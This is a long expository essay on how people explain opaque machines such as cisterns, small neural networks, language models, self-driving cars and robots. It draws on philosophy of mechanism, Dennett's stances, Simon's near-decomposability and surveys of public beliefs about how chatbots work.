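# Explaining opaque machines by their parts and by comparison with familiar machines

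## Opaque machines, and two ways of explaining them

A machine is opaque when people can see what it does but cannot follow how it does it, sometimes even when they can inspect every component. A refrigerator is opaque to most of its owners, and a large neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers, is opaque even to the engineers who trained it. People commonly explain such machines either by dividing them into parts and saying what each part does, or by saying that they work like a machine people already know. Others hold a rival view, that some machines make sense only as wholes.

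A toilet cistern is simple enough to explain both ways. The explanation by parts is that a hollow float sits on the water at one end of a lever, and the other end works a valve on the supply pipe. Flushing empties the tank, so the float drops and the lever opens the valve. Water runs in and lifts the float until, at a set height, the lever closes the valve. The explanation by comparison with a familiar machine is that the cistern stops filling when the water is high enough, as a thermostat stops the heating when the room is warm enough.

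A listener with the first explanation can repair the cistern. If the water never stops running, the cause may be a float that has sprung a leak and no longer rises, a lever that catches on something, or a worn washer in the valve. The comparison with the thermostat doesn't help with repairs, because it includes no parts that could leak or catch. But it does let the listener predict that a slowly leaking cistern will refill without being flushed, and that there is probably some way to change the level at which filling stops. The comparison also applies to cisterns that work differently inside. Some fill valves have no float and respond to the pressure of the water on a diaphragm, so the explanation involving a float and lever is false of them.

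Each explanation has a weakness. Someone can name the cistern's float, lever and valve without noticing that together they hold a quantity steady, as a thermostat does. The comparison with a thermostat introduces a small error, because a common household thermostat switches the heating fully on or off, while the float closes the valve gradually, so the inflow slows before it stops.

### Where opacity comes from

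The cistern is opaque only until somebody lifts the lid. In *How the Machine "Thinks"*, an article about machine-learning systems, Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three reasons why a system may stay opaque for longer. The first is secrecy, when a company or state hides the workings to protect a product or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is lack of training, since a person who cannot read code learns nothing from seeing it published. The third is a scale or form that even experts cannot follow, because a calculation over very many quantities at once does not match the steps people use to reason.

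The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Disclosure ends secrecy, and teaching makes up for a lack of training. A commercial chatbot may be opaque to the public in all three ways. Even if the company published every number in it and every reader had a degree in mathematics, its scale and form would still make it opaque. Starting with a network that has no opacity helps show why.

### A network small enough to follow

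A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic done by units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, which are fixed once training is over. It then adds up the results together with a constant and passes the sum on, often after replacing any negative sum with zero. The numbers that the units compute are called activations, and they change with every input. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

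The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, works through a network for the task called exclusive-or: given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, output 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and otherwise 0. A network without a hidden layer cannot do this. Switching on the second input has to raise the output when the first is off and lower it when the first is on, and a single fixed weight cannot do both. The best such a model can manage, measured by squared error, is to output 0.5 every time. Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem. In the solution that the chapter gives, and that Kang, in *Deep feedforward networks*, a set of lecture slides, also steps through, the whole network is three lines long:

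- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- output = h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

Both methods can explain this network. In terms of its parts, h₁ counts how many inputs are on, h₂ comes on only when both are, and the output is the count, minus 2 when both inputs are on. The network also behaves like a familiar machine, a staircase light with a switch at each end, where flipping either switch turns the light on or off. This comparison is accurate for all four combinations of inputs, although the staircase wiring has no counter like h₁.

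The four outputs don't settle what is inside the network either. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, describe another exclusive-or network that has just one hidden unit but gives the same four outputs. The inputs go straight to the output unit, which comes on when its total exceeds 0.5. They also go to the hidden unit, which has a threshold of 1.5 and so comes on only when both inputs are on. It then cancels their effect on the output unit through a weight of −2.

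People chose the weights in both examples, but in practice a training procedure finds them through small corrections. Rumelhart and his co-authors set out the method in general form. The procedure feeds an input through the network, compares the output with the desired one, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. Suppose the weight from h₁ to the output is 0.9 but should be 1. For the inputs 0 and 1, the network then outputs 0.9, which is 0.1 too low. The correction is the error times the activation that came through the weight, times a step size. With a step size of 0.5, the correction is 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the weight increases to 0.95. The weight from h₂ does not change, because h₂ was 0 and contributed nothing to the error. Hidden units have no desired values, so the procedure calculates each unit's share of the error by passing the output's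 error backwards along the connections.

The training examples specify the output but not what any hidden unit should compute, so nobody chooses what the hidden units do. According to the textbook chapter, training would also seldom arrive at whole numbers as clean as those above. If we multiply everything that goes into h₂ by 0.37 and change its outgoing weight from −2 to about −5.41 to compensate, the network gives the same four outputs as before. But a person who opened the file would find 0.37, 0.37, −0.37 and −5.41, and would need some time to recognise a unit that comes on when both inputs are on.

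### From four inputs to a language model

A language model does the same kind of arithmetic on text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), written at the AI company Anthropic, gives the clearest account of them for our purposes. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer takes its input from this running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result back in. After each layer, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last token into a score for each possible next token.

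The layers alternate between two types. One works on each token's vector separately and resembles the hidden layer of the exclusive-or network, but is much wider. The other consists of attention heads, each of which takes information from one token's running vector and adds it to another's. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head uses separate calculations to determine which tokens it draws on and what it carries over from them.

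Each of these steps is understandable and can be inspected in any model whose weights are public, but the steps are hard to follow together because there are so many and they overlap. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. In large models the running vector can have tens of thousands of entries, and a single wide layer typically has four times as many units as the vector has entries. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the number of units that have added their results to the vector is 100 times the number of entries in it. The results must share space, and a single entry need not stand for any one thing. Reading a billion weights at one per second would take a person almost 32 years.

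Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, divide transparency into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its calculation unaided. It is decomposable if a person can break it into inputs, parameters and computations and explain each of them. It is algorithmically transparent if a person can use mathematical analysis to understand the procedure that produces its output. Their comparison of model types lists multi-layer networks as having none of these properties. That is too sweeping, since the exclusive-or network has a hidden layer and all three properties, but it is fair for networks of any practical size. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, explains the difficulty more precisely. A single neuron performs simple arithmetic, but examining it alone does not reveal what it contributes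 to the network's behaviour. He proposes looking for better parts, such as patterns that run across many neurons. Whether trained networks have such parts is still disputed.

### Three stances towards a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what a complicated machine will do, using a chess-playing computer as his example. From the physical stance, we predict its next move from the actual state of its circuits and the laws of nature, tracing the energy of the input through to the printed reply. Dennett calls this a pointless and herculean labour, though possible in principle. From the design stance, we ignore the material and predict from what each functional part is for, assuming that every part does its job. We can do this at the level of strategy-generators and consequence-testers, multipliers and dividers, or transistors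 and switches. From the intentional stance, we credit the computer with information and goals and predict that it will make the most rational move.

Moving from the physical stance to the design stance, and then to the intentional stance, saves labour but adds an assumption each time. A design-stance prediction fails if a part is broken. An intentional prediction fails if the program is broken, or if it works as designed but the design is poor. In Dennett's view, the choice between the stances is practical, and one person can switch between them at will. The computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning the program takes the design stance, and the repairman takes the physical stance.

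Explanation by parts belongs mostly to the design stance. Float, lever and valve are named for their jobs, and the explanation assumes that they do them. When the float doesn't float, the explainer switches to the physical stance and talks about a crack in the plastic. Comparison with a familiar machine doesn't belong to any one of the three stances, because people apply whatever stance they already take towards the familiar machine. Someone who says that a cistern is like a thermostat usually means that the two share a piece of design. But people can also take the intentional stance towards a thermostat. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett spells out an explanation of this kind, in which the thermostat closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would warm it. A listener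 who understands the comparison this way will think that the cistern wants to be full. This is harmless for a cistern, but it matters more when a machine that produces fluent sentences is compared to a person.

Dennett already thought in 1971 that the best chess programs had become too complex for their own designers to view from the design stance. Those programs at least had a written design, which a trained network lacks. The design stance can still apply to a network, because Dennett never tied it to a designer. He counts "Heavy pruning will stimulate denser foliage and stronger limbs" as a design-stance prediction, and he lets the functions of parts be either intended or observed. But he does not count a diagram as a design if it carries no information about the functions of its elements, and the complete list of a network's weights is such a diagram. Someone who wants to explain the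 network by its parts therefore has to discover their functions first.

### Explanation and understanding

An explanation is something that one person says or writes, and understanding is what the listener can do afterwards. According to *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*, virtually all philosophers agree that a person can possess an accurate explanation without understanding it, for instance by learning it by rote. They also widely agree that such a person cannot draw significant inferences from the explanation, though they disagree about which inferences matter. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* gives most importance to inferences that answer what-if questions, such as what would have happened had something been different, or what will happen if somebody changes it. On this view, people show their understanding of a thing through their control over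 it, and understanding comes in degrees.

Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, ask whether there may also be different kinds of understanding, one that goes with knowing a thing's parts and immediate causes and another with knowing its functions and goals. The cistern makes that plausible, because the person who knows about the float and the person who knows about the thermostat can each answer questions the other can't.

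The exclusive-or network allows a cleaner test, which is to predict its output when both inputs are on and h₂ has been deleted. Anyone who has followed the explanation by parts can work out that the count is 2 and that nothing is subtracted from it, so the output is 2. A person who knows only that the network behaves like a staircase light can predict all four rows of the table but has no way to work out this answer.

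## What people say when asked how a machine works

Most people who explain a phone app, a chatbot or a self-driving car have seen only what it does, whereas someone who explains a cistern by its float has usually looked inside one. When researchers ask people how these more opaque machines work, they guess at parts, compare the machine with familiar ones, and describe it as having a mind. How often they do each depends a good deal on the machine and on how the researchers ask the question.

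### A phone that reads minds

In an experiment presented in 2024 at OzCHI, an Australasian conference on human-computer interaction, twenty-one technology students watched a phone app called MagicApp perform two card tricks that seemed impossible. In one, the app appeared to detect lies with uncanny accuracy. In the other, it appeared to control choices that the students thought were free.

The researchers used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person produces the behaviour that participants credit to the machine, so no AI performed either trick. Any explanation of how the AI did them was therefore wrong, and the experiment shows what explanations people give when they have almost no information.

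Each student explained both tricks, which gave 42 explanations in total. The researchers labelled each explanation as non-explanation, unresolved, concordant or revelatory. They counted 32 as pseudo explanations, which sound like explanations but don't give the method. The students named functions and sensors, and none attributed a belief or desire to the app, although they rated it as human-like.

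A sensor was a sensible guess, because a phone has a camera and a microphone. The result is still a little surprising, since audiences readily attribute a human mind-reader's act to advanced psychological skill, even when they are offered a workable alternative. The researchers connected the result with Dennett's stances and suggested that people who face a hard-to-explain AI may shift from talking about minds towards talking about functions.

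The suggestion is based on very few people. All of them studied technology, so they could name sensors and functions, and nurses or lawyers might have answered differently. The tricks were also unlike anything that phones normally do. The experiment does show that someone can rate a machine as human-like and still not explain what it does by attributing a mind to it.

### Almost 12,000 comparisons

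Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked far more people a broader question: "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" People answered by completing a sentence that began "AI is like", and were told that accuracy mattered less than how they were thinking. The researchers recruited about 1,000 Americans a month between May 2023 and August 2024, except in July 2023 and from May to July 2024, and checked that each month's group matched the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. They excluded 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's own and ended up with 11,790 valid ones.

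Software grouped the answers by similarity of meaning, and the researchers then merged the groups by hand until they had 20. These are the largest, with a few smaller ones for contrast:

| AI is like a ... | Share | One answer, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| tool | 10% | a smart calculator that still needs the right input |
| brain | 10% | an external brain that helps you solve problems |
| search engine | 9% | Google, if it pretended to be a human |
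| assistant | 8% | an average personal assistant, right most of the time |
| robot | 8% | a robot that tries to think but has no feelings |
| computer | 7% | a computer deciding how to research a prompt |
| library | 5% | an electronic encyclopedia |
| child | 4% | a child that absorbs what is around it |
| mirror | 4% | a distorted mirror |
| teacher | 3% | a professor who always has the answer |
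| friend | 2% | a genius friend without much emotional capacity |

Tools, search engines, computers and libraries make up 32% of all answers. Assistants, children, teachers, friends and thieves (the smallest group, at 0.5%) make up 17%. Comparisons to things outnumber comparisons to people by nearly two to one, though robots and brains could count as either. Some people who wrote about robots had the Terminator in mind, and others meant a machine that handles information.

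The count of comparisons to people also overstates how often participants explained AI as having a mind. One participant thought of a professor because "it always has the answer", which describes a job and could apply equally well to an encyclopedia. Another compared AI to training a dog, where you show it what to do, reward it when it does well, and it improves. This comparison describes a procedure, and does so fairly well, since training a network also works by many small corrections. Only the comparison to a child who is happy to provide output and proud of it explains AI as having a mind.

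A few people described a process instead of giving the metaphor they were asked for. One wrote that AI is a computer predicting the next word, with no understanding, which is roughly right for a language model. Another described a store of data tagged with key words, where a key word in the question retrieves all the data with that tag. This explains the machine by its parts and is clear enough to draw as a diagram, but it is false because a language model's weights contain no tagged records.

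The answers show which comparisons come to mind first, but not whether people would rather compare a machine with another one or divide it into parts, because the question asked for a metaphor. The comparisons changed during the study. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%. People became more likely to mention a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less likely to mention a computer, a search engine or a mirror. The metaphors also scored 41% higher on the researchers' measure of warmth and 8% lower on competence.

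Cheng and colleagues classified metaphors as human-like by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" is much more probable than "It is a teacher". The classification therefore depends on the noun people chose, so someone who thinks of a teacher only as a source of answers counts as much as someone who thinks the AI cares about its pupils. The participants were also different each month, so the trend doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. More people were using AI assistants over these months, and "assistant" may have become the ordinary word for the product.

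The comparisons people choose are related to how much they trust AI. Demographics, the month and how often people used AI tools together explained 12% of the variation in trust. The 20 groups of metaphors explained another 3 percentage points, and the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness a further 6. The researchers say such data cannot show whether the metaphor shapes the trust or the other way round.

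### What happens to a question typed into a chatbot

Open questions reveal what people think of unprompted, but they make it hard to say how many people hold a particular view. A survey with fixed answers helps there. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, weighted to represent the country. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the public data. Almost everyone knew what chatbots are for, as 86% chose the answer that they write and answer questions with text. Far fewer knew what a chatbot does when it receives a question:

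- 45% chose looking up the exact answer in a database.
- 28% chose guessing which words should come next, from patterns it has learned.
- 21% chose following a script of prewritten responses.
- 6% chose a human in the background who writes each answer.

The 28% are right, at least about how the model produces its words. The two popular wrong answers describe machines that people had used for years before chatbots became common. A catalogue search returns an exact answer from a database, and a bank's phone line follows a script of prewritten responses. By August 2025 some chatbots could also search the web before answering, which makes the idea of a lookup more understandable. Even then, the model composes its reply word by word instead of retrieving a finished one.

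Some of the 45% of Americans who chose the database answer may have had no view until they read it, so the figure can't be taken as the share who already thought of chatbots this way. When Cheng and colleagues let people choose their own comparison, search engines and libraries together accounted for only 14%, though one question was about AI in general and the other about chatbots. The list of options included a hidden human but no answer in which the AI itself thinks the question over, so people who think a chatbot has a mind of its own had no option that matched their view.

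The pollsters also asked how AI systems learn to write, and 39% gave the best answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought that programmers had written rules for writing, and 23% that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Older people leaned towards the programmers' rules, and the youngest most often gave the best answer. Most software followed rules written by programmers when the older respondents first used a computer, so they too may have been explaining an unfamiliar machine by comparing it with a familiar one.

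More people were right about how a chatbot learns than about how it answers. The two results are consistent, because someone who knows that a chatbot was trained on a vast amount of text can easily but wrongly conclude that it kept the text and looks things up in it.

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to find out where people get their ideas of how chatbots work. Participants built their theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and making analogies with familiar objects. These theories then influenced how they used the chatbots.

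In the survey, only 51% of respondents knew that "hallucination" refers to a chatbot's confident invention of false statements. Engineers borrowed the word from human psychology, and 21% took it literally, thinking that the AI creates images in its mind. Another 18% thought it meant that the AI gets overwhelmed by too many questions.

Using a chatbot seems to teach people very little about how it works. Mishra found that 27% of regular users chose next-word guessing and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. Non-users were slightly more likely than users to know about hallucinations (52% to 49%), but a gap that small could be chance in a survey with a margin of error of 3.2 points. The lack of an effect makes sense because a correct answer looks the same on the screen whether the machine found it or composed it, much as the four outputs of the exclusive-or network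 fit two different designs.

People do describe parts when the parts are separate enough to notice. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) reports interviews with 21 people about chatbots such as Gemini and ChatGPT and the services around them. Participants had four different models of how the chatbot and services work together, all centred on the chatbot's role. They treated the chatbot itself as a single part. Their picture of third-party arrangements, such as ChatGPT's, was simpler and more consistent than their picture of first-party ones, such as Google's. They also trusted the third-party arrangements more, apparently because the simpler picture gave them less to worry about.

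The chat window itself encourages people to explain a chatbot by what it wants or believes. According to In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, people use the same channel for a chatbot as for conversation with a human, and a few natural-sounding replies are enough to make the AI more influential. Yet surprisingly few of the answers in these studies are about a chatbot's wants or beliefs, perhaps because all the questions were about how the machine works. In studies of cars and robots, people were asked about particular actions and gave a different sort of answer.

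### Why the car stopped

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people short animated films of traffic, seen from above, with one car coloured blue. Each person saw seven of 14 scenes. In one scene the blue car slows before a right turn because a building blocks its view, and then stops for pedestrians at a crossing. For half of the participants the researchers called it a self-driving car throughout, and for the other half just a car. Everyone learned where the car was going and then responded to four requests:

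- Describe what the car did.
- Explain why it took these actions, and not others, to reach its goal. The researchers call such explanations teleological, meaning that they cite a purpose.
- Explain how the scene influenced the car. The researchers call these mechanistic, because they cite what came before and brought the action about.
- Describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently. These are counterfactual explanations.

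People often mixed the four kinds of explanation. Of the 986 usable answers to the last three requests, 73% contained at least two kinds. Even when asked only for a description, people often wrote about purposes. Of 361 descriptions, 138 (38%) contained phrases such as "to let" or "in order to". That figure is probably too high, since it comes from a search for key phrases. "Wait to" alone appeared 78 times, and someone can write that a car waited to turn without thinking about its intentions.

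A second group of 382 people then rated the 986 explanations. Answers to the mechanistic and teleological requests scored about the same for quality, and slightly higher than answers to the counterfactual ones. Content made a larger difference. For all three types of request, raters thought better of an explanation the more it seemed to deal with the car's goals, desires or intentions. This predicted their ratings better than references to other road users or to the layout of the road.

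Earlier experiments had favoured counterfactual explanations, but for much simpler machines. Gyevnar and colleagues describe one by Celar and Byrne about an algorithm that decides whether a person is over the alcohol limit for driving. People found "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit" more satisfying than a statement that 5 units had put the person above it. The algorithm applies a single rule to a single number, so one counterfactual explains nearly all of how it works. A car's behaviour in traffic depends on much more than one number, and Gyevnar and colleagues think that people deal with this complexity by treating the car as an agent with goals.

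They use "mechanistic" to cover more than explanation by parts. In the answers they print for the crossing scene, the car responds to the pedestrians, the sharp bend and the road markings. Nobody in these examples mentions a camera, a brake or a program that plans the route. The rating questions also asked only about other road users, the layout of the road and traffic laws. People who watch a car from above can see the street but nothing under the bonnet, so they explained the car by its surroundings and its goal.

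People who thought they were explaining a self-driving car wrote much the same explanations as the others. Raters judged that both groups referred to goals about equally often, and gave their explanations similar marks for quality. This is good evidence about the explainers but weaker evidence about the raters, because the rating questions called the vehicle a self-driving car whichever version the explainer had seen. The researchers also didn't tell the other group that a human was driving, but relied on them to assume it.

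Similarly, Thellman and de Graaf write in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* that people spontaneously explain a robot's behaviour with the same tools they use for human behaviour. They cite, among others, de Graaf and Malle's *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019). These tools include a distinction between reasons and mere causes. A reason is a belief or desire that somebody acts on, as when a woman takes an umbrella because she thinks it will rain. A mere cause, such as a patch of ice that makes her slip, requires no belief.

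Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which a human tries to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot, by moving a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while the robot looks away. They wanted to know whether anyone would explain what the robot did next by attributing to it the belief that the human was trying to deceive it, and 19% of participants did. Those participants were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later task about sharing resources. Robots of this kind arguably can't represent what somebody else intends, so about a fifth of the viewers explained the robot's behavior by an ability it arguably lacked. The other four fifths did not, even though the robot has a face and the scene is often used in research on how people read minds.

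### Parts, machines and minds

The studies used different machines and participants, so comparing their results directly is risky. Still, the kind of question seems to affect people's explanations more than how human the machine looks. People explained a car seen from above in terms of its goals, even though it looks nothing like a person. Students who watched MagicApp found it human-like but explained it in terms of sensors.

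When people are asked why a machine did one particular thing, they tend to answer with a purpose, especially if they already know it. Gyevnar and colleagues told their explainers the car's destination, and the teleological request itself mentioned a goal. The explainers referred more to goals and less to other road users in response to this request than to the others. This is the best evidence that the wording affects the answer, because the same people were writing about the same car and only the request changed.

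When people are asked how a machine works in general, they have no particular action or goal to explain, so they compare it with something else, usually a machine that produces similar results. A chatbot answers questions, so they compare it to a search engine or, for some people, a professor. These comparisons are based on what goes in and what comes out. Very few people in Cheng and colleagues' published examples say anything about what happens in between, and the one who described tagged data was in effect comparing the machine to a database and listing the database's parts.

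People name parts when they know of some that could do the job. The students knew that phones contain sensors, and users of a chatbot can see that it is separate from the services it connects to. Neither group had to discover a part that nobody had explained to them. Someone looking at a language model from outside sees no comparable parts, and its designers did not choose what its hidden units do.

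Explanations that attribute a mind to the machine are the hardest of these answers to interpret. Someone who says "The car stopped to let the pedestrians cross" may believe that the car has intentions, or may just be using the shortest description of what happened. Gyevnar and colleagues point to remarks such as "my laptop won't talk to the printer", which nobody takes literally. Few experiments distinguish belief in a machine's intentions from convenient wording. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that people can ascribe beliefs to a robot without thinking that it has any, and that researchers in human-robot interaction have seldom set out to ask people whether they think the beliefs exist.

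## The case for explaining a machine by its parts

The students who watched MagicApp explained its tricks by the phone's sensors. The new mechanists, a group of philosophers, think that scientists explain how cells and brains work in a similar way, by looking, though more carefully, for parts that could produce the behavior. They build on an argument by Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, about why complicated things tend to have parts that people can study one at a time.

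### Two watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) tells a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches had about 1,000 parts each. Both had to put down their work whenever a customer telephoned, which happened often. Tempus assembled each watch in one run, and an unfinished watch fell apart when he put it down. Hora made groups of ten parts that held together, joined ten of these into a larger group, and joined ten larger groups into a watch. When a call interrupted him, he lost only the group he was working on, so he prospered, while Tempus lost his shop.

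Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call while either man is adding a part. Simon compared their progress as follows:

- Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small groups, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), and Tempus only one. This favours Tempus by a factor of 111.
- A call costs Tempus about 100 parts, because he adds 100 on average before the phone rings. It costs Hora about five, or half a group. This favours Hora by a factor of 20.
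- Tempus adds 1,000 parts without a call with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which Simon put at 44 times in a million attempts. Hora adds ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about nine times in ten. This favours Hora by a factor of about 20,000.

Multiplying 20 by 20,000 and dividing by 111 gives about 3,600, which Simon rounded to 4,000.

On Simon's own assumptions, the ratio of Tempus's assembly time to Hora's is closer to 2,000. Simon counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, but nine in ten attempts succeed and use all ten parts, so the average is about 9.6. An exact calculation gives about 1,170 steps per watch for Hora and 2.3 million for Tempus. At ten seconds a step, Hora needs a little over three hours and Tempus needs almost nine months, working day and night.

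The correction doesn't affect the argument, and Simon warned against taking the number seriously for biology. He concluded that a complex thing can arise quickly from simple ones only if there are stable forms in between. The complex things that have had time to evolve are therefore made of subsystems, which are themselves made of smaller subsystems. He called such things hierarchies, whether or not any part is in charge of the others.

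Simon extended the argument to problem solving with the example of a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500. The clicks let him keep his partial progress, as working in groups did for Hora.

### What it costs to treat parts separately

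Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside them. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles.

Suppose a building has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles in each. The numbers below, invented for illustration, give the rate at which heat flow between two cubicles changes the temperature of one of them, in degrees per hour for each degree of difference between the two.

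| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The large numbers form two blocks, one for each room. Suppose that A1 starts at 30 degrees, A2 at 20, and both cubicles in room B at 15. Someone who treats the rooms separately will predict that room A settles at 25 degrees and stays there. After three hours, its two cubicles are indeed within 0.03 degrees of each other, but the room as a whole is slowly cooling:

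| Time | Predicted average of room A | Actual average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25.0 | 24.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 hours | 25.0 | 24.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 day | 25.0 | 23.1 | 1.9 |
| 10 days | 25.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

At first the error grows by about 0.1 degrees an hour, which is the link between the rooms (0.01) times the temperature difference between them (10 degrees). Each subsystem therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it is affected by the others only through their overall state. With one thermometer per room, we can predict how the whole building drifts towards 20 degrees without knowing which cubicle was hot at the start.

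This approach fails if the links between the blocks are strong. With a link strength of 0.5 instead of 0.01, the prediction for room A is off by 3.2 degrees after one hour, when its own cubicles still differ by almost a degree, so there is no period when someone could study room A alone.

Blocks of this kind need not be close together in space. Simon pointed out that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interactions over long distances, so he defined subsystems by how strongly their members interact. He also admitted a doubt about the approach. People may understand much of the world because it is hierarchic, or it may look hierarchic because they fail to notice or understand the rest. Because of the watchmaker argument, he thought the first explanation was at least half the truth.

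### From a behaviour to its parts

Simon gave a reason to expect parts but no method for finding them. Bechtel and Richardson, in *Discovering Complexity*, describe how life scientists look for them, by a procedure they call decomposition and localization. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, summarizes the procedure and defends it with the example of James Watt's governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Applied to the governor, the procedure runs like this:

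1. Identify the behaviour. The engine keeps nearly the same speed when its load changes.
2. Decompose the behaviour into tasks. Something has to respond to the speed, something has to pass that response on, and something has to change the supply of steam.
3. Localize each task in a part. Two arms on a spinning spindle swing outwards as the flywheel turns faster, a linkage transmits their movement, and a valve controls the steam.
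4. Recompose the parts, on paper or in a working model, and check that together they produce the behaviour. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing out, the valve starts to close and the engine slows down.

Rabiza lists recomposition as optional, but it is the best check that the explanation has left nothing out.

The second step is easy to get wrong. A programmer asked to control an engine's speed might write a program that measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. Watt's governor does the same job, but none of its parts compares or calculates anything. Bechtel concludes that explainers should look at what the parts do, because a list of tasks drawn up in advance may not match what they find.

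Localization often fails at the first attempt. Scientists tend to begin by attributing a whole behaviour to a single part, as Paul Broca did in 1861 when he assigned articulate speech to one area at the front of the brain. Bechtel thinks such a simple claim is worth making because new evidence can quickly show what is wrong with it. In 1874, Carl Wernicke divided language into several tasks and assigned them to different areas. If researchers then find that later stages also affect earlier ones, they have what Bechtel and Richardson call an integrated system.

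Bechtel's example of an integrated system is the part of a macaque's brain that handles vision. Felleman and van Essen counted 32 regions in it with roughly 300 connections, about a third of all possible connections. Despite these connections, some regions deal mainly with colour and others with shape or movement. The regions are independent enough for researchers to say what each one does, even though other regions constantly influence how it works.

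Some systems lack even that much independence. Bechtel and Richardson accept that scientists may then have to explain the behaviour by the interactions of many simple components, without giving each component its own task. How often this happens is disputed. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero argue that neuroscience already contains explanations that use neither decomposition nor localization.

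A system can have parts with clear tasks without being nearly decomposable. The governor's arms and the engine affect each other strongly and constantly, so nobody could predict the arms' movement for long without considering the engine. Yet a mechanic can take the arms off, test them on a bench and say what they are for. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on the chemical pathways of cells, argues that near-decomposability is the wrong kind of modularity to look for in them. Explanation by parts therefore doesn't require the near-decomposability of Simon's rooms, but without it there is no general guarantee that studying a part alone causes only a small error.

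### What counts as a mechanism, and what belongs to it

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives the best-known definition: mechanisms are "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things such as molecules and valves, and activities are what they do, such as binding, turning and pushing. The definition includes both because a list of parts does not explain anything without a description of what the parts do to each other.

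Machamer and colleagues give the example of how the voltage inside a nerve cell rises. Electric charge spreading along the cell repels a corkscrew-shaped piece of protein in its membrane, which turns and opens a channel. Other pieces of the protein then move into the channel, where their charges make it selective for sodium, and sodium flows into the cell. A complete description has no gaps, so a reader can follow how each stage brings about the next. If nobody can yet fill in a stage, Machamer and colleagues call the description a sketch.

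Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, prefer to define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organization. They worry that starting and finishing conditions lead people to think of mechanisms as linear. The governor supports their view, since it adjusts the steam for as long as the engine runs, without reaching a finish. But the disagreement is small, because Machamer and colleagues also allow for mechanisms that work in cycles.

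Functional analysis, an older idea proposed by the philosopher Robert Cummins in 1975, explains what a system can do by breaking that ability into simpler ones, without locating them in particular parts of the system. The simpler abilities add up to the original one when exercised in an organized way. A part's function is whatever it contributes to the original ability. For example, we can analyse exclusive-or as counting the inputs that are on, detecting when both are on and, if so, subtracting two from the count.

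This functional analysis fits both of the exclusive-or networks described earlier. In the network with two hidden units, h₁ does the counting, while in the network with one, the output unit adds up the inputs itself. The analysis alone doesn't show which unit to damage to disrupt the counting. A mechanist also wants to know which part performs each function, because the same analysis is true of machines with different parts.

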